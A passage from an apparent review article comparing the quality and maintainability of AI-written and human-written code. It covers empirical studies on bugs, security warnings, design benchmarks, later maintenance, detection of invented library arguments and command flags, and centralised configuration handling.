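Programming contests offer many human solutions to the same problems. Molison, Moraes and colleagues had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o solve Python problems from contest and practice websites, then used SonarQube to check both the model's solutions and the human ones (*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, ESEM 2025).

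The published percentages correspond to 427 bugs in the human solutions and 20 in those GPT-4o wrote from the problem alone. SonarQube also estimated that GPT-4o's issues would take less time to fix. The difference was large on introductory problems (3.75 minutes for GPT-4o's solutions against 7.20 for the human ones) but small on competition problems (6.14 against 6.95).

The researchers also ran a sample of 15 solutions from each group. All 15 human solutions were correct, but only 8 of GPT-4o's were. When the prompt also contained human solutions to the problem, 13 were correct. A version of GPT-4o with further training on 240 problems produced code with the fewest SonarQube issues overall, but only 7 of its solutions were correct, the lowest number of any group.

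The ratio of 427 to 20 may partly reflect how much code each group contained. The collection stores several human solutions for each problem, and Molison and colleagues don't report the number of solutions or lines in each group. Contest code is also an unusual standard for quality, since it only has to give the right answer once and nobody has to maintain it. In one example, SonarQube reported a critical issue in a working human solution because it imported everything from a library it never used.

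*Code Quality of Open-Source LLM* (Dong, 2025), a master's thesis, compared three models' solutions to 378 Python tasks with human solutions. The models' code had fewer code smells on average, 1.77 against 4.27, but the kind of fault mattered more than the number. The human programmers mostly broke style rules, while undefined names were among the models' most common faults. For example, one model defined `PEOPLE_COUNT` and then used `PEOPEN_COUNT`, an error that would stop the program.

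Some of the undefined names may have existed in the projects that the tasks came from, so Dong's count probably includes false alarms.

### CodeRabbit's "1.7 times"

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (December 2025) gives a much less favourable figure for AI code. CodeRabbit sells an AI tool that reviews code, and the post ends by inviting readers to try it. The company analysed 470 pull requests to open-source projects. It labelled 320 as AI-assisted because they contained signs of an AI co-author, and assumed that people had written the other 150 alone. It acknowledges that some of those 150 may also contain AI code.

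Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports that automated review tools found an average of 10.83 issues per AI-assisted pull request and 6.45 per human-written one.

| Severity | Issues per 100 human pull requests | Issues per 100 AI-assisted pull requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 240 | 341 | 1.4 |
| Major | 257 | 447 | 1.7 |
| Less serious | 148 | 295 | 2.0 |
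| All | 645 | 1,083 | 1.7 |

(The "less serious" row follows from the other figures.)

Serious issues made up a slightly smaller share of the total in AI-assisted pull requests (73%) than in human ones (77%), although CodeRabbit writes that severity "escalates with AI". CodeRabbit also seems to overrate severity. It counts an average of 2.4 critical issues per human pull request, which is hard to reconcile with software that mostly works.

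The headline ratio doesn't control for pull request length. If the AI-assisted pull requests were 1.7 times as long, the two groups would have the same number of issues per line. It is far from certain that they were longer, since Mao and colleagues found that commits with AI code changed fewer lines and files than human ones. The ratio also doesn't account for the type of task, the project or the programmer's experience, and it counts any false alarms as issues.

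Readability issues were more than three times as common in AI-assisted pull requests as in human-written ones, and logic and correctness issues were 75% more common. Security issues overall were about 1.5 times as common. People made more spelling mistakes and wrote code that was slightly harder to test.

Kodus, another company that sells code review, found a similar ratio. Its *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 22,743 AI-written pull requests and reports 1.6 times as many findings per AI-written pull request as per human-written one. The headline calls these findings "bugs", but only a third of the tool's suggestions led to a change in the code. The other two thirds weren't necessarily false alarms, since developers sometimes ignore good advice, but a finding is still weaker evidence than a confirmed bug.

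### Why the answers differ

None of the main comparisons meets all five requirements.

| Comparison | Same task | Similar size | Evidence of authorship | Same detector | Unit of the main count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improta and colleagues | Yes | No | Models wrote the code for the study | Yes | Function |
| Mao and colleagues | No, but the same project | Yes | Comments in the code | Yes | 1,000 lines |
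| Molison and colleagues | Yes | Not reported | A model wrote the code for the study | Yes | Share of all issues |
| CodeRabbit | No | No | Signs of an AI co-author | Yes | Pull request |

Detectors count different things as faults, and a single rule can decide the result, as the underscore rule did. Results also differ for hard-coded passwords and keys. Semgrep found more of them in all three models' Java code than in the human code, whereas Mao and colleagues, who searched for them separately, found more in human code.

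Even basic findings about style can reverse when the task changes. The models in the benchmark wrote Python functions with fewer branches than the human ones. On a different set of problems, *code_transformed* (2025) found that every model's Python code was more complex than the human code, while all but one of the models wrote simpler code in C and C++. According to *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (2026), an earlier study of 984 solutions to the short tasks in HumanEval found that neither people nor OpenAI's models were consistently better.

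Newer models can have different weaknesses from older ones. Improta and colleagues gave 2,000 of their Python and Java tasks to both GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, and gpt-oss-20B, from 2025. The newer model wrote fewer functions with security warnings in both languages, but its Python code had more quality warnings. Combining models from several years into one result for "AI code" can hide these differences.

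The benchmark scanned the models' raw answers, while Mao and colleagues scanned code that developers had kept. Human review is the most obvious difference between the two studies, and it may well explain why AI code did better in the study by Mao and colleagues. To find out, researchers would have to scan the same AI code with the same tool before and after review. CodeRabbit's pull requests fall somewhere in between, because an open pull request may not yet include the changes a reviewer will ask for.

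### Which differences recur?

AI-written and human-written code have much the same types of fault. In the benchmark's Python code, Semgrep found 45 types of weakness in the human functions and between 43 and 45 in each model's. Mao and colleagues found the same two most common types in AI and human code, and CodeRabbit found no category that occurred only in AI-assisted pull requests. But these detectors mostly check for known human mistakes, so they might miss a fault that only a model would make.

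At least in Python, AI-written code that nobody has yet reviewed has more security warnings than human-written code. This was true of all three older models and of Claude Opus 4.8. The difference was especially large for command injection, with between 7,318 and 13,419 warnings for each of the older models and 2,243 for the human code. But Mao and colleagues did not find a higher rate of high-severity alerts in the AI-written Python code that developers had kept.

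Total fault counts do not differ consistently between AI-written and human-written code. Unused code was typical of the models in the benchmark, but in real projects it made up a larger share of the alerts about human code than of those about AI code. Findings on error handling also conflict. CodeRabbit found nearly twice as many error-handling gaps in AI-assisted pull requests as in human ones, and Parris's scanner flagged overly broad error handling more often in AI files. In the benchmark's Python code, however, Semgrep flagged missing checks for unusual conditions far more often in the human functions than in any model's.

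These comparisons can't show whether models are worse than people at keeping a project's settings consistent. The benchmark examined one function at a time and left out faults in how the parts of a project fit together, so it would miss a web service that uses three names for one time limit. CodeRabbit counted misconfigurations but combined them with errors in logic and dependencies.

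## Does AI-written code stay easy to change?

Code that works can still be hard to change. In the web service with three names for one time limit, a programmer who wants to change how the limit works has to find the flag, the variable and the line in the manual, then work out which of them matter. The standard ISO 25010 defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently people can modify a product. Some researchers infer maintainability from properties of the code that are thought to make changes harder, such as code smells, duplicated lines and deeply nested conditions. Others have someone change the code, then measure how long the change takes and whether the result works.

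Most studies examine the code itself rather than later changes to it. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, March 2026) reviewed 24 empirical studies. Twelve assessed maintainability and nine assessed complexity, with some overlap. Its list of measures includes code smells, estimates of technical debt, broken coding rules and formulas based on a program's size and branching, but not how long a later change took or whether it succeeded. One of the 24 studies did look at how developers modified AI-written code on GitHub.

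Smells and complexity are at best predictors of later effort. For coding agents, experiments from 2026 suggest that they are poor ones.

### One question mark in CCMenu

It often takes an experienced programmer to notice that a working change will make the next one harder. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes an example from CCMenu, a Mac program that shows whether a project's automatic builds have succeeded. CCMenu already worked with GitHub, and Doernenburg asked an agent to write the equivalent code for GitLab, a similar service.

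A request to GitLab can include a token, a kind of password for private projects, but public projects don't need one. In the programming language Swift, a question mark after a type means that the value may be absent, so CCMenu's GitHub code normally declares the token as `String?`. The agent, Windsurf running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, left out the question mark in the GitLab functions:

```swift
func requestForGroupProjects(group: String, token: String)
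```

Nothing went wrong until another part of the program called this function with a token that might be absent, which produced a compiler error. Doernenburg pasted the error into Windsurf, and Windsurf changed the call:

```swift
requestForGroupProjects(group: name, token: apiToken ?? "")
```

The `??` supplies an empty string if there is no token. The program then compiles and mostly works, but a missing token is now represented in two ways, and every other call to the function needs the same addition. A better fix is to add one question mark to the function's declaration.

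Doernenburg's agents made other choices like this. One proposed a cache that the program didn't need. One wrote new code in several places to build web addresses, although CCMenu already had functions for this. Some of the new code ignored a setting that lets developers replace the server's address during testing, so the duplication also made the configuration inconsistent. Doernenburg found the code from Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 better, though still not of high quality, and now uses that tool regularly. This is one programmer's experience with one feature, and Doernenburg calls it an anecdote.

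### A benchmark that inspects the design

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, turned judgements of this kind into automatic checks. They wrote 21 cases, each a small C++ project with one or more change requests, hidden tests and hidden structural checks. The structural checks search the source code for signs of a good design or a common shortcut. A model solves a case only if its code passes both the tests and the structural checks. Ten cases have a single request, and the other eleven have a series in which the model builds each change on its own earlier code.

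One case concerns a function named `add`. Over three steps, the model has to make it work for ordinary whole numbers, two kinds of decimal number and large whole numbers. Most models wrote a separate definition for each:

```cpp
int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }
float add(float a, float b) { return a + b; }
double add(double a, double b) { return a + b; }
long long add(long long a, long long b) { return a + b; }
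```

A template does the same job in one definition, from which the compiler generates a version for each type:

```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

Both pass the ordinary tests, but the structural check accepts only the template. With the first design, a programmer who wanted to support another type would have to write a fifth definition. Of the 23 combinations of model and tool, 17 failed the case in this way. (One of the paper's tables gives 13, but that table accounts for only 32 of the 64 such failures that the researchers report across the benchmark.)

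| Cases | Attempts | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 483 | 36.2% |
| Single request | 230 | 53.5% |
| Series of requests | 253 | 20.6% |
| Dependency control | 46 | 4.3% |

Dependency control means keeping one part of a program from relying on other parts that it doesn't need. Only two of the 46 attempts at it succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, each running as an agent, performed best, solving 12 of the 21 cases. No scores for newer models seem to have appeared.

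Poor design accounts for only part of these low scores. In 244 of the 483 attempts, the code did not compile or failed the ordinary tests. Of the 239 working solutions, 64 failed the structural check, and this 27% failure rate is a fairer measure of design. The agents could read files but could not compile or run anything, so they had no chance to correct ordinary errors. This may also have contributed to the poor results on series of requests, where an early error can cause every later step to fail.

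The structural checks also depend on the researchers' idea of good design. Zhu and colleagues tested each check on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses, but many programmers would accept four one-line functions. The researchers didn't ask programmers to extend the two versions of `add` to see which took longer.

### When another programmer takes over

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, did measure later changes. Their trial had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, and two phases:

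1. Some participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. They produced 39 working solutions with an AI assistant and 37 without one.
2. New participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Of the 75 who finished, 40 had started from code written with AI and 35 from code written without it.

The median time in the second phase was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it, but the times varied so much that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 90 minutes saved with AI to 38 minutes lost. The quality of the extended code did not differ significantly either. The researchers measured quality partly with a score from CodeScene, the company where Borg works.

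The trial was too small to show that the two kinds of code are equally easy to extend. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The completion times are also rough, because about half of all participants took breaks and many later estimated their working time from memory. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase finished, and the completion times would not show whether difficult code had made more of them give up.

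In the first phase of the trial, people using AI finished about 31% faster, though most of them already liked working with AI. There was no sign that the next programmer to work on the code lost the time saved, but the trial can't rule that out.

The results may not apply to code from current agents. The trial ran from October 2024 to January 2025, and most AI users worked with code completion or chat, while none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. A few AI users produced far more code than anyone else, including one who added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a large library. But the median AI user added only 123 lines, compared with 166 for those without AI. No similar trial of code from newer agents seems to exist.

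### Projects that adopted Cursor

A trial that lasts a few hours can't show how a project changes over months. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied this in open-source projects that had adopted the AI code editor Cursor. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because growing projects may be more likely to adopt new tools and would have become more complex anyway. The researchers therefore built a comparison group:

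1. They searched GitHub for projects with a Cursor settings file and at least 10 stars. This gave 806 projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025.
2. For each of the main adoption months, they took up to 10,000 other projects. They used each project's age and past activity to estimate how likely it was to adopt Cursor.
3. They matched each adopter with the three most similar non-adopters in the same programming language. Many adopters shared a match, so the comparison group had 1,380 projects.

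He and colleagues then used a method called difference-in-differences. If complexity rose by 50% in the adopters and by 10% in the comparison group over the same period, the simplest version of the method would attribute only the extra 40 percentage points to Cursor. Their more elaborate version predicts how each adopter would have developed without Cursor.

| Measure | Estimated effect of adopting Cursor |
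|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |
| Complexity of the whole project | +41.6% |

(The paper's discussion gives 25% for complexity, which conflicts with its results.)

Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month. This gain in speed disappeared after two months, but the increases in warnings and complexity lasted.

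Much of that increase came from the projects getting bigger, since larger programs normally have more warnings and more total complexity. In a second analysis that accounted for changes in size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. The 9% figure is the better guide to whether the code itself became harder to follow.

He and colleagues also tested whether complexity slowed later work. According to their model, when a project's complexity doubled, its developers added about 39% fewer lines in the following month. (The paper's figure of 64.5% is instead the increase needed to return to the original number.) This is only indirect evidence about effort, because developers may add fewer lines for other reasons, such as having finished the main features.

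Under the same model, a 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%, far too little to cancel the initial gain. The researchers suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Some projects in both groups also used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025 rather than with programming without AI.

### What later commits can reveal

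Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, followed more than 1,000 files in 100 popular projects and found that developers changed the AI-written files less often than the human-written ones. Changes to AI-written files most often extended a feature, while changes to human-written files were more often bug fixes.

A file that nobody touches may be well written, but it may also be unimportant or too confusing to risk changing. The comparison between agent and human code can also reverse from one project to the next. In Rahman and colleagues' data on the project weave, developers had modified 17.2% of the lines that agents wrote under human supervision and 93.2% of the human lines. In the project mini-qr, the figures were 73.3% and 1.3%.

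When Devin modified its own code, it typically did so within three days of the merge, but a quick change isn't necessarily a repair. Rahman and colleagues read 20 of these changes and found that 14 continued the original work.

Which agent wrote the code may matter more than whether an agent or a person wrote it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five agents with human programmers. On several measures, code quality and maintenance after merging differed more among the agents than between agents and human programmers.

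Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, examined Extractor, a 21,000-line Python tool for recovering data formats from Apple software. Claude wrote all of the code over several weeks, in response to 678 instructions. Leith divided the code into 1,848 small blocks and traced the history of each. Most blocks never changed after their first commit, and 79.2% of the changes were in the three modules that did the most exploratory work. Without a comparable human-written project, it is hard to know whether this code is unusually stable, and a few weeks is too short to show how it will age.

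The records of Leith's sessions include mistakes that do not appear in the commits. In 15 of 105 cases in which Claude wrote code and ran tests, the tests exposed a real error, and Claude fixed it before committing. Eight errors were in the tests and four were in the program. In the other three cases, Claude had made a correct change but had not updated the tests or scripts that depended on it.

Leith also found that Claude's statements to the user were 94.3% accurate when it reported or verified a fact, but 79.4% accurate when it proposed a design change. Someone who inherits such a project and asks Claude how to restructure it should therefore check the advice carefully.

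Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a much larger comparison in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*. They will have agents redo fixes that people made before 2021, then compare how the human and AI versions develop from release to release. They have published the plan but no results. They too will rely on static analysis, so they will not measure how much work the later changes take.

### Will agents do the maintenance?

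Rahman and colleagues found that people made almost nine in ten of the later commits that modified agents' code. If agents take over this work, poor structure might matter less, because an agent doesn't get tired of reading a muddled file. But poor structure may slow agents down too.

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested this with six pairs of projects. The projects in each pair behaved the same, but one broke many more of the rules in SonarQube, which the researchers' employer sells. To create the pairs, agents made three clean projects messier and cleaned up three messy ones. In one pair, the clean version had 94 issues and the messy one had 2,825.

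Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It succeeded equally often on both, but on the cleaner code it used 7–8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The two versions had the same architecture, so the experiment can't show what happens when the main parts of a program depend on each other in the wrong way.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, asked whether agents have more trouble with agents' code than with people's. They used problems from four existing benchmarks:

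1. They deleted the contents of the functions that a later fix would have to change, but kept the functions' names and arguments.
2. An agent wrote the missing code. The researchers used its version only if it passed the project's existing tests and did not already solve the later problem.
3. The agent then tried to solve that problem twice, starting once from its own version and once from the original human code.

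The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent solved fewer problems when it started from its own code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. On average, the success rate fell by about 4 points for bug fixes, 6 for new features and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

Complexity and other standard measures mostly did not explain the difference. The best predictors were small changes in how the code checked its input and handled errors. Two versions can pass the same tests but handle an unusual input differently, and a later change may depend on that behavior.

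In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. The study tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

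Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own work. The table uses a stricter standard that also requires the tests for all earlier changes to pass.

| State of the agent's earlier code | Tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
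| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

When an agent's earlier code was correct, it was about as good a starting point as the developers' code. Nearly all the disadvantage came from earlier mistakes. The tests were hidden, so the agents didn't know their previous change had failed, and they rarely repaired it by chance. In one project, an agent wrote faulty code for splitting text into lines, then reused it in the next task, which it also failed.

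Some of these failures had little to do with how the code was written. In 28% of the cases with failing tests, the agent had produced no valid change in the previous step, so the next task started from a project missing something the developers' version had.

It is unclear why correct agent code caused problems for Patel and colleagues but not for Pan and colleagues. Every later task in Patel's experiment involved functions the agent had rewritten, whereas about a quarter of the later tasks in Pan's were independent of the earlier changes. The models in Patel's experiment may also have seen the human versions of those public projects in training, which would make the human code easier for them to work with. Pan's experiment also doesn't rule out a small penalty. With correct earlier code, agents completed the new task itself 1.4 points less often when they built on their own work, and the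 true difference could plausibly be as large as 4 points.

Pan and colleagues also found no link between the complexity of an agent's earlier change and failure at the next task. But half the projects had fewer than 1,750 lines of Python, and the developers' own changes typically affected 17 lines. An agent can read most of a project that small before it starts, which it can't do with a program of several hundred thousand lines.

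## Which checks catch these defects, and which prevent them?

Ordinary checks find some invented options but few disagreements between files. In the patchwork study, the type checkers, tests and security scanners missed 65 of the 67 findings (97%). The table shows why, by listing what five checks would report for two earlier examples. The first is the web service whose server takes its time limit from `--timeout`, whose worker reads `REQUEST_TIMEOUT` and whose manual recommends `TIMEOUT_SECONDS`. The second is the invented option `retries`, which a model might write in a call to `requests.get` or in a configuration file.

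| Check | Three names for one time limit | `retries=3` in a call | `retries = 3` in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Nothing | An unknown argument, given the right type information | Nothing |
| Tests that use stand-ins | Nothing | Nothing, if the stand-in replaces `requests.get` | Nothing |
| Security scanner | Nothing | Perhaps the missing time limit | Nothing |
| Schema validation of the file | Nothing | Nothing | An unknown field, if the schema forbids them |
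| Start in a clean environment | Nothing | An error, if the program makes the call as it starts | Nothing |

A type checker can reject `retries` only if it has a list of the arguments that `requests.get` accepts. Without one, it may allow any argument. A test that calls the real function fails immediately, but many tests replace that function with a stand-in so they can run without a network, and a simple stand-in accepts any argument. The scanner may flag the same line because the request has no time limit, which is a real but separate problem.

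The web service passes all five checks. A clean start is good at exposing missing packages and undeclared variables without defaults, but here both components have a default and start normally. To expose the mismatch, a test has to run both components with the limit set above the worker's ten seconds. With `--timeout 15` and a test website that takes 12 seconds to respond, the report fails after ten seconds. Lowering the limit would hide the fault, because with `--timeout 1` the server times out after one second, as it should, whatever the worker does.

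### How many library inventions can static analysis find?

Type checkers are the most promising of these tools for catching invented arguments and functions. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) measured how many they find. The study defines a hallucination as code that would work if the functions or arguments it uses existed. In practice, the researchers counted programs that stopped with one of four Python errors: a missing module, a failed import, an unknown attribute or a wrong type. Wrong-type errors cover invented parameters but also some ordinary mistakes, such as passing a list where a library expects a number.

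The tasks came from three benchmarks: DS-1000 (1,000 problems that use 7 libraries), Odex (945 problems, 79 libraries) and BigCodeBench (1,140 problems, 139 libraries). The models were Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemma 2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B, all old or small by current standards. The researchers ran two type checkers, Mypy and Pyright, and gave both automatically generated descriptions of the libraries. They also built a grammar that accepts only calls the libraries' documentation allows. For comparison, they asked OpenAI's o3-mini whether each program would run.

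| Method | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Grammar | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

(Share of hallucinations that each method flagged, from the lowest to the highest of the six models.)

Results for a single model varied just as widely. Pyright flagged 84% of GPT-4's hallucinations on DS-1000 and 24% on BigCodeBench. It also raised many false alarms, as only 34% of the GPT-4 programs it flagged on BigCodeBench contained any error.

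The type checkers flagged some hallucinations for the wrong reason. The researchers inspected 200 hallucinations from each benchmark by hand. On DS-1000, at least one of the two checkers had flagged 56.7% of them, but for the right reason in only 37.6%. On BigCodeBench the figures were 23.0% and 10.0%, and on Odex 19.0% and 4.0%. A developer who followed the other warnings would have looked for the problem in the wrong place.

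Based on the same inspection, a better static tool could find at most an estimated 77.0% of hallucinations on DS-1000, 70.5% on Odex and 48.5% on BigCodeBench. The rest depend on information that isn't in the code. For example, a program may work on one column of a table but fail on another that mixes numbers with text. The estimates rely on judgement and partly reflect the benchmarks. About a third of the inspected cases from Odex and BigCodeBench arose because the task didn't specify what kind of data to expect, so it is debatable whether the model invented anything in those cases.

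Current tools are well below that limit, partly because library descriptions are incomplete and often omit what an argument may contain. A tool can also fail to identify where a function came from. In one program, a model gave scikit-learn's `CountVectorizer` an invented argument, `punctuation_pattern`. The grammar missed it because the program had imported `CountVectorizer` directly, and the grammar checks only calls that begin with the library's name.

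(The abstract reports inventions in 8.1–40% of responses. Judging by the tables, these are shares of the programs that failed. For the three small models, the shares of all responses were between 5.4% and 22.2%.)

Finding an error did not make it much easier to fix. o3-mini was given the failed programs and their errors, with or without a report from the type checker Pyright, and asked to repair them. On DS-1000, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 85.3% without the report and to 82.1% with it. The share that gave the right answer rose only from 47.7% to 49.3% without the report and to 48.7% with it. Most of the programs that stopped crashing therefore gave wrong answers, which are harder to notice than crashes.

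Miranda-Pena and colleagues conclude that repair mostly leaves inventions in place, but the result depends on the benchmark. On DS-1000, inventions became a much smaller share of the remaining errors for all six models. On BigCodeBench, the share hardly changed for the three larger models, and on Odex it rose for the three smaller ones.

A complete official list of names avoids some of the guesswork. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) builds one from the specification in Android's development kit. The list contains every public class, constant and method, including inherited ones, and the tool checks each name in the generated code against it. This works well for a platform whose owner publishes such a specification, but many Python libraries have nothing comparable.

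### Checking flags before a command runs

Most command-line programs do publish a list of their flags, in their help text. Althoubi used this in September 2026 to check commands before an agent runs them. The verifier has three steps:

1. Ask the shell whether the command's syntax is valid, without running the command.
2. Check that the program is installed.
3. Look for each flag in a list extracted from the program's help text and manual page. If the extraction found no flags, accept the command.

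The test used 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid commands that people had written for a public collection of examples. Althoubi made the other 7,944 by altering valid commands to introduce four kinds of error, in equal numbers: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long flag such as `--retries`, and an invalid short flag such as `-q`.

The first two steps caught every missing program and syntax error and rejected no valid commands. The third step caught 91.6% of the invalid flags, but it also rejected 198 of the 1,986 valid commands (10.0%), in every case because the extraction had missed a flag that existed.

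The 91.6% is not very informative because Althoubi chose invalid flags that were absent from the help text, and the verifier checks against the same text. It should catch nearly all of them wherever it has a list of the tool's flags, which it had for 91.1% of the tools. Real mistakes may differ. The verifier would accept a flag that exists but does something else, and it can't check whether a valid command does what the user wanted.

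The alarms' usefulness depends on how often agents write invalid flags, which nobody seems to have measured. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 commands and 2% have an invalid flag.

| | Verifier objects | Verifier accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid flag | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Valid command | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms, roughly one in six, would be correct. If 10% of the commands had an invalid flag, about half of the alarms would be correct.

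Althoubi offers two ways to reduce false alarms. The first is to ignore flags with a single hyphen and several letters, such as `-sort`, because these may be several short flags written together. The verifier then rejects 7.0% of valid commands, and about one in five alarms in the example would be correct. The second is to check only long flags, which lowers the share of valid commands rejected to 2.3%. If all 20 invalid flags in the example were long, there would be about 18 correct alarms and 23 false ones. Checking only long flags may work better for AI-written commands if models mostly invent readable names like `--retries`, but this is a guess.

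Even then, more than half of the alarms would be false, so blocking every suspicious command would be a nuisance. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only for bad syntax or a missing program, and warning the agent about suspicious flags. The agent can then check the help text and continue if the flag exists.

### One place for every setting

None of these tools would repair the web service, but a different design would have prevented its problem. The usual advice is to let only one part of a program read flags, variables and files, and to have everything else use the result:

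```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Settings:
    timeout_seconds: float

def load_settings(file, env, flags):
    values = {"timeout_seconds": 30, **file, **env, **flags}
    unknown = values.keys() - {"timeout_seconds"}
    if unknown:
        raise SystemExit(f"Unknown settings: {unknown}")
    seconds = float(values["timeout_seconds"])
    if not 0 < seconds <= 600:
        raise SystemExit("timeout_seconds must be from 0 to 600")
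    print(f"timeout_seconds = {seconds}")
    return Settings(seconds)
```

The three arguments contain only the values that the user supplied, under the same names. For the environment, the program reads variables that start with a prefix such as `REPORTS_` and removes the prefix. When a name appears more than once, Python keeps the last value, so the line that begins with `values` produces the usual order of precedence, in which a flag overrides everything else.

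The server calls this function once and sends the limit to the worker with each job, so the worker has no variable of its own to read. The setting's name also becomes part of the code. If another file uses `settings.timeout_secs`, a type checker can report that no such field exists, which it could not do for an environment variable's name.

No study seems to have tested whether this design reduces inconsistencies in AI-written programs. The closest evidence concerns code that predates coding agents. Zhang, He and colleagues (2021), in *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems*, read 1,178 changes to configuration in HDFS, HBase, Spark and Cassandra, four large systems for storing or processing data. All four already read their settings through shared functions. Even so, when programmers used an existing setting in a new place, 29 of the 151 new uses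 (19%) were inconsistent with the old ones:

- Nine gave different error or log messages.
- Seven used the value differently. In HBase, one piece of code ignored capital letters when it checked for the value "kerberos" and another did not.
- Six relied on a setting that the project was retiring.
- Four checked the value differently.
- Three had a different default.

A shared way to look up a setting is therefore not enough if each caller still sets its own default and runs its own checks. A settings object would prevent those seven cases, but it would not stop two callers from using the same valid value in different ways.

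Sharing a setting can also go too far. Of 45 changes to how existing settings worked, 12 split up a setting that had controlled several things at once. In the web service, if the server and the worker share a 60-second limit, the server may stop waiting just before the worker's answer arrives. The server should have a limit a few seconds longer, which it can calculate from the same setting.

### Unknown names and silent changes

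If the configuration file contains a line such as `retries = 3`, `load_settings` stops the program with a message that names the setting. The same rule catches a misspelled variable if it has the right prefix. It can't catch `TIMEOUT_SECONDS`, which lacks the prefix, so the manual would still need correcting.

The case for rejecting unknown names rests on engineering experience. One drawback is that an older version of the program will reject a file written for a newer one.

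There is better evidence that programs often fail to report bad values. *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that infers from a program's source code which values each setting accepts, then deliberately breaks those rules and records how the program reacts. The tool found 743 bad reactions in seven server products. The program silently changed the value in 378 cases and silently ignored the setting in another 221. Only 26 were crashes or hangs. One commercial storage product read a file size of `9G` as nine bytes, and the web proxy Squid treated `yes` as "off".

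Inconsistent units also caused trouble. Most size settings in the Apache web server are in bytes, but `MaxMemFree` is in kilobytes. The storage product's time settings used five units, from microseconds to hours, and their names included the unit to limit confusion. The field above is called `timeout_seconds` for the same reason.

The researchers then examined 392 past configuration problems in four of the products and estimated that better checks and design could have avoided 24.5% to 38.0% of them, depending on the product. Many of the others involved values that were valid but not what the user needed, or settings that had to match another program's.

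Printing the effective settings helps catch values that are valid but wrong. If the original server and worker had each printed their limits, the operator would have found 60 in one log and 10 in the other. A fuller version would also print where each value came from and leave out passwords. This measure, too, is supported only by engineering experience.

### Checking values at start-up

A program can check a setting when it starts or wait until it needs the value. Waiting is risky for settings used only in an emergency. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) describes a timeout in HDFS that the program reads only when one of its main servers fails and another has to take over. If the value is invalid, the takeover fails.

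A study of six systems found that between 4.7% and 38.6% of their reliability settings, depending on the system, had no early check. At one storage company, errors that stayed hidden after start-up made up 47.6% of customers' configuration problems but 75% of the severe ones. In Squid, a path to a program that didn't exist went unnoticed until the system tried to use it days later. The failure lasted more than seven hours, and the diagnosis took 48 hours.

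Their tool, PCheck, finds the code that will eventually use each setting and runs a safe imitation of it at start-up. It caught more than 75% of 58 real errors of this kind. Most projects can begin with simpler checks. In the four cloud systems that Zhang and colleagues studied, 40 of the 69 new checks for particular settings only tested whether a value was missing, out of range or obsolete. Programmers usually added such checks late, and 50 of the 67 changes to checking code followed a problem users had reported.

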